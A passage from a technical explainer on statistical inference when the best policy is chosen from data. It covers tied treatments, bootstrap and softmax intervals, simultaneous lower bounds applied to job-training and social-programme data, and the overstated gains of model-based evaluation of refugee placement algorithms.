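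Here, the ordinary bootstrap intervals fall short of their nominal coverage by at most three percentage points, and tiny differences between treatments lower coverage as much as exact ties do. The m-out-of-n intervals are 23% longer than the ordinary ones if both treatments work equally well for every patient, and 3% longer if every patient clearly responds better to one treatment.

Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical Inference in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, construct intervals for the same coefficients that are also guaranteed to be valid near ties in large samples. They first test which patients have a second-stage effect indistinguishable from zero. For those patients, they calculate upper and lower limits on the error the corner could cause, whatever the true effect, and bootstrap these limits. The intervals are conservative when some patients are tied and have exact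 coverage in large samples when none are. In nine settings with 150 patients, their coverage was between 94.3% and 97.1%, and they were up to 3.5% shorter than m-out-of-n intervals. With three second treatments instead of two, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage fell as low as 88.5%, while these intervals' coverage stayed at or above 94%.

Laber and colleagues also examined a simpler remedy, which shrinks small estimated effects towards zero before step 3. This removes most of the bias when two treatments are exactly tied but adds bias when they are nearly tied. Its intervals had only 76% coverage in a setting where the second treatment mattered after one of the first treatments but not after the other.

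### Replacing the maximum with a weighted average

All of these methods rely on linear regressions. In their article on softmax smoothing, Whitehouse and colleagues construct an interval for the optimal value that allows flexible machine-learning models. They replace the maximum for each patient with

$$\mathrm{sm}^{\beta}(u_1,\dots,u_N)=\frac{\sum_k u_k e^{\beta u_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

where u₁ to u_N are the patient's average outcomes under the N treatments. This is a weighted average with the same softmax weights that SIREN uses for prompts, and β corresponds to 1/τ. A larger β puts more weight on the best treatment.

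An older alternative, *softplus*, is the logarithm of the sum of the terms exp(βu), divided by β. For two treatments whose outcomes differ by Δ, the two approximations are

$$\mathrm{softmax}=\max-\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}},\qquad \mathrm{softplus}=\max+\frac{\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})}{\beta}$$

At a tie, softmax is exact because any weighted average of equal numbers is that number. Softplus adds N equal terms and is therefore too high by log(N)/β. Suppose the better treatment has a recovery rate of 40% and β is 20:

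| Recovery rate, other treatment | Softmax weights | Softmax | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% and 50% | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| 35% | 73% and 27% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 20% | 98% and 2% | 39.6% | 40.1% |

Softmax is least accurate for small but non-zero gaps. Its error is greatest when the gap is 1.28/β, or 6.4 percentage points here.

The bias in the optimal value therefore depends on how many patients have small non-zero gaps. Suppose half the patients are tied and the others have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 40 points. With β at 20, softmax makes the optimal value 0.26 points too low and softplus makes it 2.0 points too high. Doubling β cuts the softmax bias to a quarter, but the softplus bias only to about half.

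Whitehouse and colleagues express this as a *margin condition*, which limits how common small gaps can be. The density of non-zero gaps of size t must be at most a constant times t to the power δ − 1, for some positive δ. In the example, δ is 1, so the density is bounded. A larger δ means fewer near-ties. The condition doesn't limit the share of exact ties. Under this condition, the softmax bias is at most of order β to the power −(1+δ).

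### How much to smooth

The true average outcomes are unknown, so an outcome model has to predict them. As in the doubly robust estimate for a fixed policy, the analyst corrects the predictions using the observed outcomes:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[s_i+\frac{w_i\{1+\beta(\hat Q_i-s_i)\}}{p_i}\,(y_i-\hat Q_i)\right]$$

Here Q̂ is the predicted outcome for the treatment the patient received, w is that treatment's softmax weight, s is the softmax average of the patient's predictions and p is the propensity. Cross-fitting keeps each patient's outcome out of the models used for that patient.

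The smoothing bias must be small compared with the standard error, so β must grow faster than n^(1/(2(1+δ))), or n^(1/4) if δ is 1. But the correction can leave an error of order β times the model's mean squared error, and this must also be small compared with the standard error. Even a very good model has a mean squared error of about 1/n, so β must grow more slowly than √n. If δ is 1, the model's typical error must shrink faster than n^(−3/8), whereas n^(−1/4) is enough for many other doubly robust methods.

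The outcome model matters here even if the propensities are known, because its predictions also determine the weights. With β at 22, a model that wrongly predicts a 5-point gap for a tied group makes the estimate for that group about 1 point too low, even after the correction. Whitehouse and colleagues also give a version that requires only that the difference in outcome between treatments be linear in known features. The outcome under a baseline treatment can then be arbitrarily complicated, and slower convergence rates are enough.

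Under these conditions and bounded outcomes, they prove that

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat V-V^*)\to N(0,\Sigma)$$

so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors to either side is valid in large samples. The variance Σ is the same as for evaluating a fixed policy that picks at random among equally good treatments. In an evenly randomised trial, this halves the noise variance from patients with two tied treatments, because the outcomes of both treatment groups contribute to the estimate.

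This result is compatible with Hirano and Porter's impossibility theorem because it holds for a fixed population as the sample grows. For any given sample size, some gaps are still small enough to cause bias. Suppose that a trial randomises 10,000 patients evenly between two treatments with recovery rates near 50%. One treatment is clearly better for half of the patients, and the other half all have the gap in the first column of the table. Whitehouse and colleagues multiply the minimum growth rate by log log n in their experiments, which gives a β of 22 if δ is 1. With a perfect outcome model, the results would be:

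| Gap for half of the patients | Average underestimate of the optimal value | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 95.0% |
| 2 points | 0.4 points | 90.5% |
| 4 points | 0.6 points | 86.0% |
| 8 points | 0.6 points | 87.6% |
| 16 points | 0.2 points | 93.9% |

Near-ties therefore reduce coverage when many patients have a similar small gap. If the second group's gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 40 points, the underestimate would be only about 0.2 points. The smoothing error is always downward, so a one-sided lower bound remains valid in this example, but the upper end of the interval is too low.

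### Which method to use

For a trial with a few hundred patients and linear regressions, the m-out-of-n bootstrap and the intervals of Laber and colleagues are practical, and simulations support their use for coefficients. Both methods refit the regressions in every resample, and the double bootstrap multiplies the number of refits, which would take too much computation with a neural network. Softmax smoothing needs a fixed number of models, such as five outcome models and five propensity models with five-fold cross-fitting. Earlier methods for the optimal value that allow both flexible models and ties need more fits as the sample grows. Softmax intervals also narrow at the rate 1/√n, while m-out-of-n intervals narrow at the slower rate 1/√m.

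However, the best β depends on how common near-ties are, which the analyst doesn't know, and Whitehouse and colleagues give a range of growth rates, not a value for a particular log. The best β also depends on the outcome's units. If the analyst records recovery as 0 or 100 instead of 0 or 1, β must be divided by 100 to give the same weights. A very large β doesn't avoid the problem, because it puts nearly all the weight on the treatment with the higher prediction. The estimate then becomes an ordinary cross-fitted one, and the models from different folds can rank the treatments differently for tied patients. An analyst can at least repeat the calculation with several values of β and report how much the interval moves.

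The softmax interval is for the optimal value, not the value of the rule a hospital ends up using. Near-ties make the interval's upper end too low, so before giving up on tailoring treatment because the upper end is low, a hospital should check that it stays low with a larger β.

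## Job training and social programmes: bounds that hold for every policy at once

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, used a large experiment to choose who should be offered job training. The US Department of Labor commissioned the experiment in 1986 to measure the benefits and costs of training under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). A lottery made two thirds of the applicants eligible for eighteen months of training and job-search help. According to *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022), about 65% of the applicants with an offer took part, compared with 1% of the others. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore estimated the effect of the offer, which a government controls.

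Kitagawa and Tetenov's method, *empirical welfare maximisation* (EWM), estimates the value of every rule in a policy class by inverse propensity weighting and picks the rule with the highest estimate. Welfare means the average outcome, here earnings over the 30 months after assignment. Adding $1,000 to everybody's earnings can change which rule the method picks, even though it doesn't alter the effect of training, because the weights of the rows that agree with a rule add up to a slightly different total for each rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov avoid this by subtracting the average outcome from every outcome before the search.

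The rules use an applicant's earnings before the programme and years of education. One class contains rules that are linear in these two variables, and a more flexible class adds the square and cube of education.

### How flexible a class is

The more flexible a class, the better it can fit chance patterns in the log. Flexibility is often measured by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people whom the rules in the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. Rules of the form "treat everyone above a cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can treat the lower-scoring of two people and leave out the higher-scoring one. On a chart of education against earnings, a straight line can divide three people in all eight ways but can't divide four people in all sixteen, so the linear JTPA rules have a VC dimension of 3. The flexible JTPA rules have a VC dimension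 of 5. A straight line can produce at most about 85 million of the 2 to the power 9,223 possible divisions of the 9,223 applicants in the data.

Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that the average regret of the chosen rule is at most

$$C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

where v is the VC dimension, n the number of rows, M the range of possible outcomes, κ a lower limit on the probability of each treatment and C a fixed constant. They also prove that no other method can beat the rate √(v/n) in all populations. Ties do no harm to this guarantee, because it concerns the value of the chosen rule and not which rule it is. If the class contains the ideal rule and treatment effects close to zero are not unusually common, regret shrinks at the faster rate of n to the power −2/3, as it did for the cut-off in the invented disease.

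However, a limit on average regret is not a confidence interval for the gain. Kitagawa and Tetenov attach bootstrap intervals to their estimates. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) gives their estimated gains as $1,180 per applicant, or $404 after the cost of training. For its own linear rules, it estimates a gain of $1,285 (95% interval $901 to $1,668), or $533 after costs (95% interval $120 to $946). These intervals use a normal approximation for rules built from estimated treatment effects.

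### One critical value for the whole class

The methods for trials with tied treatments need a tuning constant that depends on how common near-ties are. A *simultaneous bound* needs no such constant. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, compute it as follows:

1. Estimate the value of every policy in the class, the standard error of each estimate, and the correlations between the estimates.
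2. Draw one random error for every policy from a normal distribution with these correlations. Measure each error in standard errors, and record the largest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded maxima is the critical value q.
4. For each policy, subtract q times its standard error from its estimate.

All the resulting bounds hold at once unless the largest standardised error in the real log exceeds q, which happens in 5% of samples. They therefore hold for the chosen policy, whether the organisation chose it for its score, its cost or its popularity with staff. The projection interval for two prompts works the same way but is two-sided. The bounds remain valid when policies tie, because the method bootstraps the separate errors and not the maximum of the values.

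In the example with sixteen equally good prompts, the critical value rises from 1.645 to about 2.73, because sixteen independent errors all stay below 2.73 standard errors with probability 0.95. The winner's average score of 0.635 then gives a lower bound of 0.635 − 2.73 × 0.02, or about 0.58. The ordinary bound was 0.602, which wrongly implied an improvement on the current prompt's 0.60. To show an improvement with the new bound, the winner would need to score at least 0.655.

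The critical value grows slowly with the number of policies, from about 3.9 for a thousand unrelated policies to 5.3 for a million. Correlation between the policies' errors lowers it. If the sixteen prompts' errors had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the critical value would be 2.14, and with perfect correlation it would be 1.645 again. Neighbouring eligibility rules share nearly all their errors, as the apnoea rules did, so the critical value for a class of 85 million such rules is far lower than it would be for 85 million unrelated prompts.

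*On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) points out that treating everyone is a policy that doesn't have to be chosen from the data. Its ordinary lower bound, with a critical value of 1.645, is therefore also a valid lower bound for the optimal value of any class that includes it. This bound works well in the JTPA data, where targeting adds little to the estimated gain from offering training to everyone.

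### Counting only the errors that matter

A simultaneous bound allows for errors in the estimated value of every policy, including policies too poor ever to be chosen. The *numerical delta method*, which Hong and Li introduced in 2018, is meant to count only the errors for the best policies. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) applies it to the JTPA data. The paper's rules maximise the average earnings of the worst-off share α of applicants, and setting α to 1 gives the ordinary value.

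The method starts with the multiplier bootstrap that SIREN uses for prompts, here with one random multiplier per applicant. Call the resulting noise for each policy G*(π). The method then adds a small multiple ε of this noise to every policy's estimate and measures how much the maximum moves:

$$\frac{\max_\pi\{\hat V(\pi)+\varepsilon\,G^*(\pi)\}-\max_\pi \hat V(\pi)}{\varepsilon}$$

To get a lower bound, the analyst takes the 95th percentile of this quantity over many draws, divides it by √n, and subtracts the result from the winning estimate. For a two-sided interval, the analyst uses the 95th percentile of the quantity's absolute value instead.

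If ε were 1/√n, this would be the ordinary bootstrap of the winning score. A larger ε has the same effect as the smaller resamples of the m-out-of-n bootstrap. Any of the tied policies can then have the maximum score, and clearly worse ones stop affecting the maximum if ε shrinks slowly as the log grows. Fan and colleagues set ε to n^(−1/4), which corresponds to resamples of about 96 of the 9,223 applicants, with the spread rescaled to the full sample.

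The table gives their results for the flexible class.

| Whose average earnings the rule maximises | Offer to everyone | Best rule found | Normal 95% interval | Numerical delta 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off 25% | $451 | $546 | $446 to $646 | $156 to $937 |
| Worst-off 50% | $3,419 | $3,527 | $3,269 to $3,785 | $2,898 to $4,156 |
| Worst-off 80% | $9,522 | $9,691 | $9,310 to $10,072 | $8,984 to $10,398 |
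| All applicants | $16,520 | $16,678 | $16,233 to $17,123 | $15,776 to $17,581 |

Among all applicants, the best rule offers training to 95% and raises average earnings by an estimated $158 compared with offering it to everyone. Searching for the best rule could have produced an estimate that large even if no rule improved on offering training to everyone.

The numerical delta intervals are about two to four times as wide as the normal ones, which assume a single best policy. For all applicants, the interval extends almost four standard errors to either side, while a two-sided simultaneous interval for sixteen unrelated policies would need only 2.95. The choice of ε is probably the reason. With 9,223 applicants, the added noise is about ten times the sampling error, or roughly $2,200. Offering training to nobody gives average earnings of $15,241, only $1,437 below the best rule, so even that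 policy often has close to the highest value in the draws. In theory the method gives narrower intervals than a simultaneous bound, but at this sample size and with this ε it rules out almost no policies. Fan and colleagues also used only 100 draws, which leaves five beyond the 95th percentile.

Fan and colleagues favour the normal intervals here because of a simulation. They trained a generative model on the JTPA data, used it to create a million artificial applicants, and drew 1,000 samples of 2,000 applicants and 1,000 of 10,000. The normal intervals contained the true optimal value in 91.8% to 93.5% of the smaller samples and 94.3% to 95.3% of the larger ones. The estimates were still too high, by an average of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in the larger samples, so, as in the earlier examples, a one-sided lower bound would probably fail more often than the two-sided figures suggest.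 They did not simulate the coverage of the numerical delta intervals, which take much longer to compute.

The numerical delta interval, like the softmax interval, is for the optimal value, so the value of the rule that a government adopts may be below the interval's lower end. A simultaneous lower bound on the adopted rule's value is also a lower bound on the optimal value, because the optimal value is at least as high.

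### Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound

An organisation with a lower bound for every policy could also use the bounds to make the choice. Chernozhukov and colleagues propose this in their article, which they revised in October 2026. Their rule, PoLeCe (short for the article's title), picks the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat V(\pi)-q\,\hat s(\pi)$$

where ŝ is the policy's standard error, and reports that value as the result. In large samples, the true value of the chosen policy is at least as high as the reported figure with a probability of about 95%.

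The regret bound follows from a short argument. Suppose that all the lower bounds hold. The chosen policy's true value is then at least its own lower bound, which by construction is at least the lower bound of the truly best policy. That bound falls short of the optimal value by the best policy's standard error times q, plus whatever bad luck its estimate had. With a probability of about 90%, therefore,

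$$V^*-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\; s_0\,(q_0+q)$$

Here V* is the optimal value, s₀ is the best policy's standard error, and q₀ is 1.645 if only one policy is best. The corresponding bound for EWM contains the largest standard error in the class, because EWM can choose a policy whose very noisy estimate is highest by chance.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the rule to American social programmes. The Policy Impacts Library, an online database, gives an estimate of each programme's *marginal value of public funds*, the benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. They use the 14 programmes with estimates from randomised trials and finite standard errors, and let the government divide a budget among them in any proportions. They treat programmes for people over 25 separately from those for younger people.

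| Recipients | Selection by | Division of the budget | Estimated value per dollar | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | highest estimate | all to "wrap-around" employment services | 1.39 | −2.14 |
| Over 25 | highest lower bound | 96.9% Medicaid for single adults, 2.7% JTPA training, 0.4% wrap-around services | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | highest estimate | all to Head Start (preschool) | 1.84 | 0.48 |
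| 25 and under | highest lower bound | 51.4% Head Start, 48.6% Wisconsin Scholars Grant | 1.64 | 0.76 |

The standard error is 1.11 for the wrap-around services and 0.04 for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Choosing the services would raise the estimate by 0.23 but lower the bound by more than 3. If Medicaid is truly the best use of the money, the regret bound is 0.19 when the policy is chosen by its lower bound and 3.6 when it is chosen by its estimate. JTPA training for adults, with an estimate of 1.38 and a standard error of 0.40, gets a small share because its error is independent of Medicaid's, so moving a little money to it raises the estimate without making the total less precise.

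For younger people, both leading programmes have large standard errors, 0.47 for Head Start and 0.38 for the grant. Splitting the money between them reduces the combined standard error to about 0.30, because errors in the two estimates partly offset each other. Even so, the lower bound of 0.76 doesn't establish that a dollar spent produces a dollar of benefit.

These figures depend on rough inputs. Chernozhukov and colleagues calculated the standard errors from the upper ends of published intervals, although some of those intervals are asymmetric or reflect more than sampling error. The researchers also assume that the programmes' errors are independent and ignore uncertainty about how the original studies forecast future earnings.

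Allowing every possible division of the budget raises the critical value. If the government could fund only one of the eight adult programmes, it would be 2.49 instead of about 3.2. Medicaid alone would then have a lower bound of about 1.06, slightly better than the 1.04 for the mixture. For the six youth programmes, restricting the choice to one would give a bound of 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.76 when every division is allowed. The government has to fix the class of policies in advance, because calculating both bounds and reporting the better one would be another search.

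Poor policies also raise the critical value, because their standardised errors count in the maximum however far behind the policies are. Chernozhukov and colleagues offer a two-step version that reduces this effect. The first step uses part of the 5% error rate for preliminary bounds that identify the policies that are almost certainly inferior. The second step gives the errors of those policies less weight in the maximum. This can lower the critical value, but the smaller error rate left for the second step raises it, so the extra step helps only if the class contains enough clearly bad policies.

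### What the guarantee costs

Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound can mean rejecting the one with the highest expected value because the log contains too little evidence about it. Chernozhukov and colleagues used data on 691 people from a trial of savings devices in Kenya to choose among five options, such as a lockbox or a shared savings pot, for each combination of sex and marital status. There were 625 possible rules. The rule with the highest estimated spending on preventive health products had an estimate of 890 shillings and a lower bound of 100. The rule with the highest lower bound had an estimate of 587 and a bound of 366. The estimate for the control group was 299.

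They also simulated this trial and two others, one of nudges to encourage immunisation and one of payments for sobriety in India. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the optimal value.

| Simulated outcome | Average regret, highest estimate | Average regret, highest lower bound | 95th percentile, highest estimate | 95th percentile, highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 8.0% | 8.9% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
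| Vaccinations per dollar | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Health spending, Kenya | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Days worked, India | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

Selecting policies by their lower bound gave lower average regret in two of the four settings and avoided the worst outcomes in three. In the Kenyan setting it did worse on every measure of regret, because the best rule there also had the largest standard error.

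The design of the simulations partly explains that result. They treat the original estimates as the true values, and a noisy estimate is more likely than a precise one to be the highest by luck. The simulated "best" rule may therefore rank first because of the winner's curse. The simulations also draw independent errors for all 625 rules, although many of them treat most people identically. Independent errors raise the critical value, which increases the penalty on imprecise rules, so the Kenyan result probably overstates the loss from selecting by lower bound.

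Chernozhukov and colleagues respond that their rule is not designed to minimise average regret. They show that a decision maker who dislikes risk, and whose beliefs match the estimates and standard errors, will choose an allocation that maximises the estimate minus some multiple of the standard error. For someone indifferent to risk, the multiple is zero, so they choose the allocation with the highest estimate.

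But even someone indifferent to risk should distrust a noisy estimate if the other programmes provide information about what is plausible. Suppose that the true values of adult programmes vary around 0.85, the average of the eight estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best guess for each programme is then a weighted average of its own estimate and 0.85, with less weight on noisier estimates. This gives 0.91 for the wrap-around services, 1.12 for job training and 1.16 for Medicaid, so even someone indifferent to risk would rank the services last of the three. With a standard deviation of 0.5, job training would be just ahead of Medicaid, at 1.17 against 1.16. Selection by lower bound gives job training less than 3% of the money in either case. It penalises noisy estimates much more than scepticism about them would justify, and only a real need for the guarantee can justify the extra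 penalty.

Andrews and Chen study this need in their 2025 working paper *Certified Decisions*. As Chernozhukov and colleagues describe it, a certified decision comes with a limit on the loss that holds with a stated probability. Andrews and Chen argue that such decisions suit people who don't trust any single set of probabilities. They also show that for any certified decision, there is one at least as good that prepares for the worst case within some confidence set. PoLeCe is a worst-case decision of this kind, with the simultaneous lower bounds as its confidence set. The result does not show that PoLeCe is the best of these decisions, since other confidence sets lead to other choices.

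An organisation can also report the simultaneous bounds without using them to choose the policy. In the Kenyan trial, it could adopt the rule estimated at 890 shillings and report its bound of 100, which remains valid. That bound is below the control group's estimate of 299, so it would not show that the rule helps. Applying the method to the gain over the control group would be a more direct test.

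## Refugee placement: large gains reported where none exist

The corrections described so far deal mainly with luck in scores computed from real outcomes. Studies of refugee placement have usually computed scores from a model's predictions instead, which is called *model-based evaluation* or the direct method. A model can make the same error in every sample, and choosing the policy with the highest score favors policies whose scores are inflated by such errors as readily as those whose scores are inflated by luck.

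Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) proposed an algorithm that decides where in a country newly arrived refugees should live, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. For each location, they trained a separate set of gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) to predict whether a given refugee would find work there. The algorithm then searched for the allocation with the highest predicted employment, sending each location as many families as it had received. For 919 refugees in the United States, the employment rate after 90 days was 34%, and the model predicted 48% under the new allocation, a relative gain of 41%. For 888 refugees in Switzerland, third-year employment was 15% and the prediction was 26%, a relative gain of 73%.

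Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues (*Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, 2018) built similar software for the American resettlement agency HIAS and estimated gains of 22% to 38%. They used LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

Both teams tested their algorithms on refugees who arrived after the training period. But the same model chose each new placement and predicted its result, so the teams could not check the prediction against a real outcome.

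### A simulation with nothing to gain

Bastani and colleagues tested this method in a simulation where no allocation can beat random placement. Each refugee's chance of finding work is the average of two numbers, one for the refugee and one for the location. Suppose two refugees have the numbers 0.6 and 0.2, and two towns with room for one refugee each have 0.5 and 0.1. The expected number of refugees who find work is half the sum of all four numbers, or 0.7, regardless of who goes to which town. The same holds for any number of refugees as long as every location is full.

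Bastani and colleagues copied the refugees' characteristics and the relative sizes of 43 locations from the 2018 American study. They trained models on 33,000 randomly placed refugees, then used them to place 250 successive groups of 1,000 new ones. With gradient-boosted trees, model-based evaluation gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%, although there was no real gain. The false gains were smaller with LASSO and with honest random forests, which use separate data to build each tree and to compute its predictions, but other versions of the simulation reversed this ranking. Bastani and colleagues stress that the simulation shows only that this way of evaluating the real algorithms can produce large estimated gains when there are none, not that the algorithms are ineffective.

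### Why resampling reproduces the false gain

Trapp and colleagues had checked their result with a bootstrap. They refitted the model on 1,000 resamples of the training data, kept the chosen placements fixed, and scored them with each refitted model. The average result was within 2% of the original for almost all scenarios, and they concluded that uncertainty in the predictions had not inflated the gains.

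Bastani and colleagues ran the same check in their simulation with 250 resamples. Refitted LASSO models gave a false gain at least as large as the original. With refitted gradient-boosted trees, the false gain was smaller but still large. Honest random forests removed most of the bias, but in other set-ups their estimates had large errors in both directions.

In an invented example, a refugee's true chance of finding work is 34% in every town, but the model predicts 45% for one of them. Of the 11-point error, 6 points come from the model's simplifications and would recur with any training data. The other 5 arise because earlier arrivals in that town happened to do well.

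1. The program sends the refugee to this town because 45% is the highest prediction.
2. A resample draws on the same earlier arrivals, and the refitted model makes the same simplifications. Its prediction is therefore close to 45%, perhaps between 42% and 48%.
3. The average over many resamples stays near 45%. The narrow spread reflects the model's variance, meaning how much its predictions depend on which rows it was trained on. It contains no information about the 6-point bias.
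4. A model trained on different refugees would not share the 5 points of luck, but it would still predict about 40%.

An analyst can learn the 34% only from the outcomes of similar refugees who went to this town. The bootstrap reduces the false gain for some models because each resample leaves out about 37% of the rows, so a model that memorised rows with lucky outcomes gains less from them.

Even when separate data are used to choose the policy and train the evaluation model, the remaining bias is

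$$E[\hat V_{\text{model}}]-V(\hat\pi)=E\bigl[\hat Q(X,\hat\pi(X))-Q(X,\hat\pi(X))\bigr]$$

where Q is the true average outcome for a refugee with characteristics X at a given location and Q̂ is the model's prediction. The right-hand side is the model's average error at the placements the policy chooses. It can be large even if the average error over the log is zero.

### A model that passes every check

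Researchers who use model-based evaluation usually defend it by saying that the model is accurate and stable, that the log comes from random assignment, that the model family includes the true model, or that they trained the evaluation model on separate data. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which all four claims are true and the reported gain is still false.

Suppose a lottery sends 1% of refugees to town A and 99% to town B. In either town, a refugee's expected earnings relative to the average are $100 times x, where x is a standardised measure of job prospects. An analyst fits a regression with one coefficient for x and another for any extra effect of x in town B. The correct coefficients are 100 and 0.

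Because almost everyone lives in B, the data barely distinguish these values from 50 and 50. The analyst uses *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty is smaller for an even split, since 50² + 50² is half of 100². With a penalty weight of 0.1 and unlimited data, the fitted coefficients are 50 and 45.

| Job prospects | True earnings, either town | Predicted in A | Predicted in B |
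|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | +$100 | +$50 | +$95 |
| x = −1 | −$100 | −$50 | −$95 |

The model's best policy sends everyone with below-average prospects to A and everyone else to B. If x is normally distributed, the model predicts that this raises average earnings by $18, but the true gain is zero.

None of the four defences detects the error:

- **Accuracy and stability.** The model captures 99.5% of the predictable variation in the log, because 99% of the rows come from B. Its large errors are in A, where the policy sends half the refugees.
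- **Random assignment.** The lottery rules out confounding, but the penalty still distorts the coefficients.
- **A well-specified family.** The regression could have had the correct coefficients, but the penalty led it to choose others.
- **Sample splitting.** A second model trained on different refugees has the same penalty and arrives at almost the same coefficients, so it confirms the $18.

A weaker penalty reduces the bias. With a weight of 0.001, the reported gain falls to about $3. For a fixed population, the bias disappears if the penalty shrinks towards zero as the log grows. Bastani and colleagues prevent this in their proof by making town A rarer as the log grows. The example therefore shows that the four defences give no guarantee at any given sample size, although the bias can still disappear as the log grows.

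If the model family does not contain the truth, the fitted model can greatly overestimate a policy's value even with unlimited data and no penalty. In another example, the outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment, then drops sharply just before the maximum dose. Suppose the outcome peaks at 10 at a dose of 0.99 and is zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin explains 96% of the variation across evenly spread doses. A policy chosen using this line would set the dose at 1, where the predicted outcome is 9.95 but the actual outcome is zero.

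Model-based evaluation is common well beyond refugee placement. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for articles that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement in the abstract. Of the 55 they found, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose and score the policy. The most common defence, given in 25 articles, was predictive accuracy. Only nine reported confidence intervals for the improvement, and none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation. But none of the 53 used data from a randomised trial, so IPW with known propensities was not an option for most of them.

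### What real outcomes can establish

IPW on held-out randomised data avoids the bias because it uses only real outcomes, but few rows may match the policy's choices. In the two-town example, a test set of 10,000 refugees contains about 50 people with below-average prospects who were placed in town A, each with a weight of 100. If individual earnings vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of $100, the estimated value has a standard error of about $10. Its 95% interval extends about $20 either side, so even a test set this large may not rule out the false gain of $18.

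Having many locations makes the problem worse. If the policy sends each location its usual number of people, the variance of IPW is roughly proportional to the number of locations. With 43 locations, 1,000 test refugees and an employment rate of 34%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, even for the lower-variance version of IPW, which divides by the sum of the weights. With that standard error, the 14-point gain reported in the American study would not be statistically significant. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would require about 24,000 test refugees.

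Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem, in which there are enough rows to train a convincing model but too few to check its policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes taking the later IPW test into account when choosing the policy.

### The reply

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both refugee teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by re-evaluating the American placements using real outcomes. They first kept the 2018 study's exact models and placements. They then used Bayesian regression trees to make new placements for everyone who arrived in 2016, both with all families placed at once and with families placed one by one as they arrived.

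The table shows the gains in percentage points over actual employment rates of about 34%, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the "pooled" rows, the algorithm treats all locations with less than 1% of placements as one location and distributes people among them at random, which avoids the largest weights.

| Placements | Small locations | Model's prediction | IPW | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
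| Original, 2018 study | separate | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, 2018 study | pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| New, all at once | separate | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New, all at once | pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| New, one by one | separate | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
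| New, one by one | pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |

These results use each location's historical share of placements as its propensity. When the researchers instead estimated propensities from refugees' characteristics, the reported gains ranged from 8 to 21 points, and seven of the eight IPW and doubly robust intervals excluded zero.

Every estimate is positive, which is good evidence that the algorithm would have helped. Bansak and colleagues also conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results, but the intervals are too wide to establish that. For the original placements with separate locations, both intervals include zero and the model's 13.2 points, so the model could have been right or overstated the gain several times over. The rows of the table also share many of the same refugees, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The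 intervals should probably be even wider, because the variance formulas treat each person's placement as an independent draw, although families are placed together.

The reply also explains that a penalised model might underestimate the gain if it shrinks real differences in how well people suit each location. The ridge example shows the opposite effect, in which shrinkage makes people with poor prospects look better off in a rarely used town. Both effects can occur in the same model, and its predictions alone don't show which is larger.

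### A randomised trial of the algorithm

A trial that randomly assigns cases to the algorithm or to the usual procedure avoids the matching problem, because every case assigned to the algorithm counts towards the estimate. With 26 locations, IPW on the same number of randomly placed cases would have a standard error roughly 2.5 times the trial's.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,000 cases (individuals or families) in Switzerland's 26 cantons. Between January 2020 and June 2023, placement officers received either the algorithm's recommendation or a random one that met the same quotas, without knowing which. Officers followed about 97% of the recommendations. Over the next three years, refugees in the control group were employed in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by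 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33.

The closest comparison with the 2018 Swiss prediction is individual employment after 36 months. It rose by 4.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5, compared with a predicted 11. The relative gain was about 10% instead of 73%, mainly because employment in the control group was 45%, compared with 15% in the earlier data. The winner's curse may explain part of the shortfall, but the trial also imposed quotas by nationality, used fewer predictors and optimised only half of the cases, and the pandemic disrupted the labour market.

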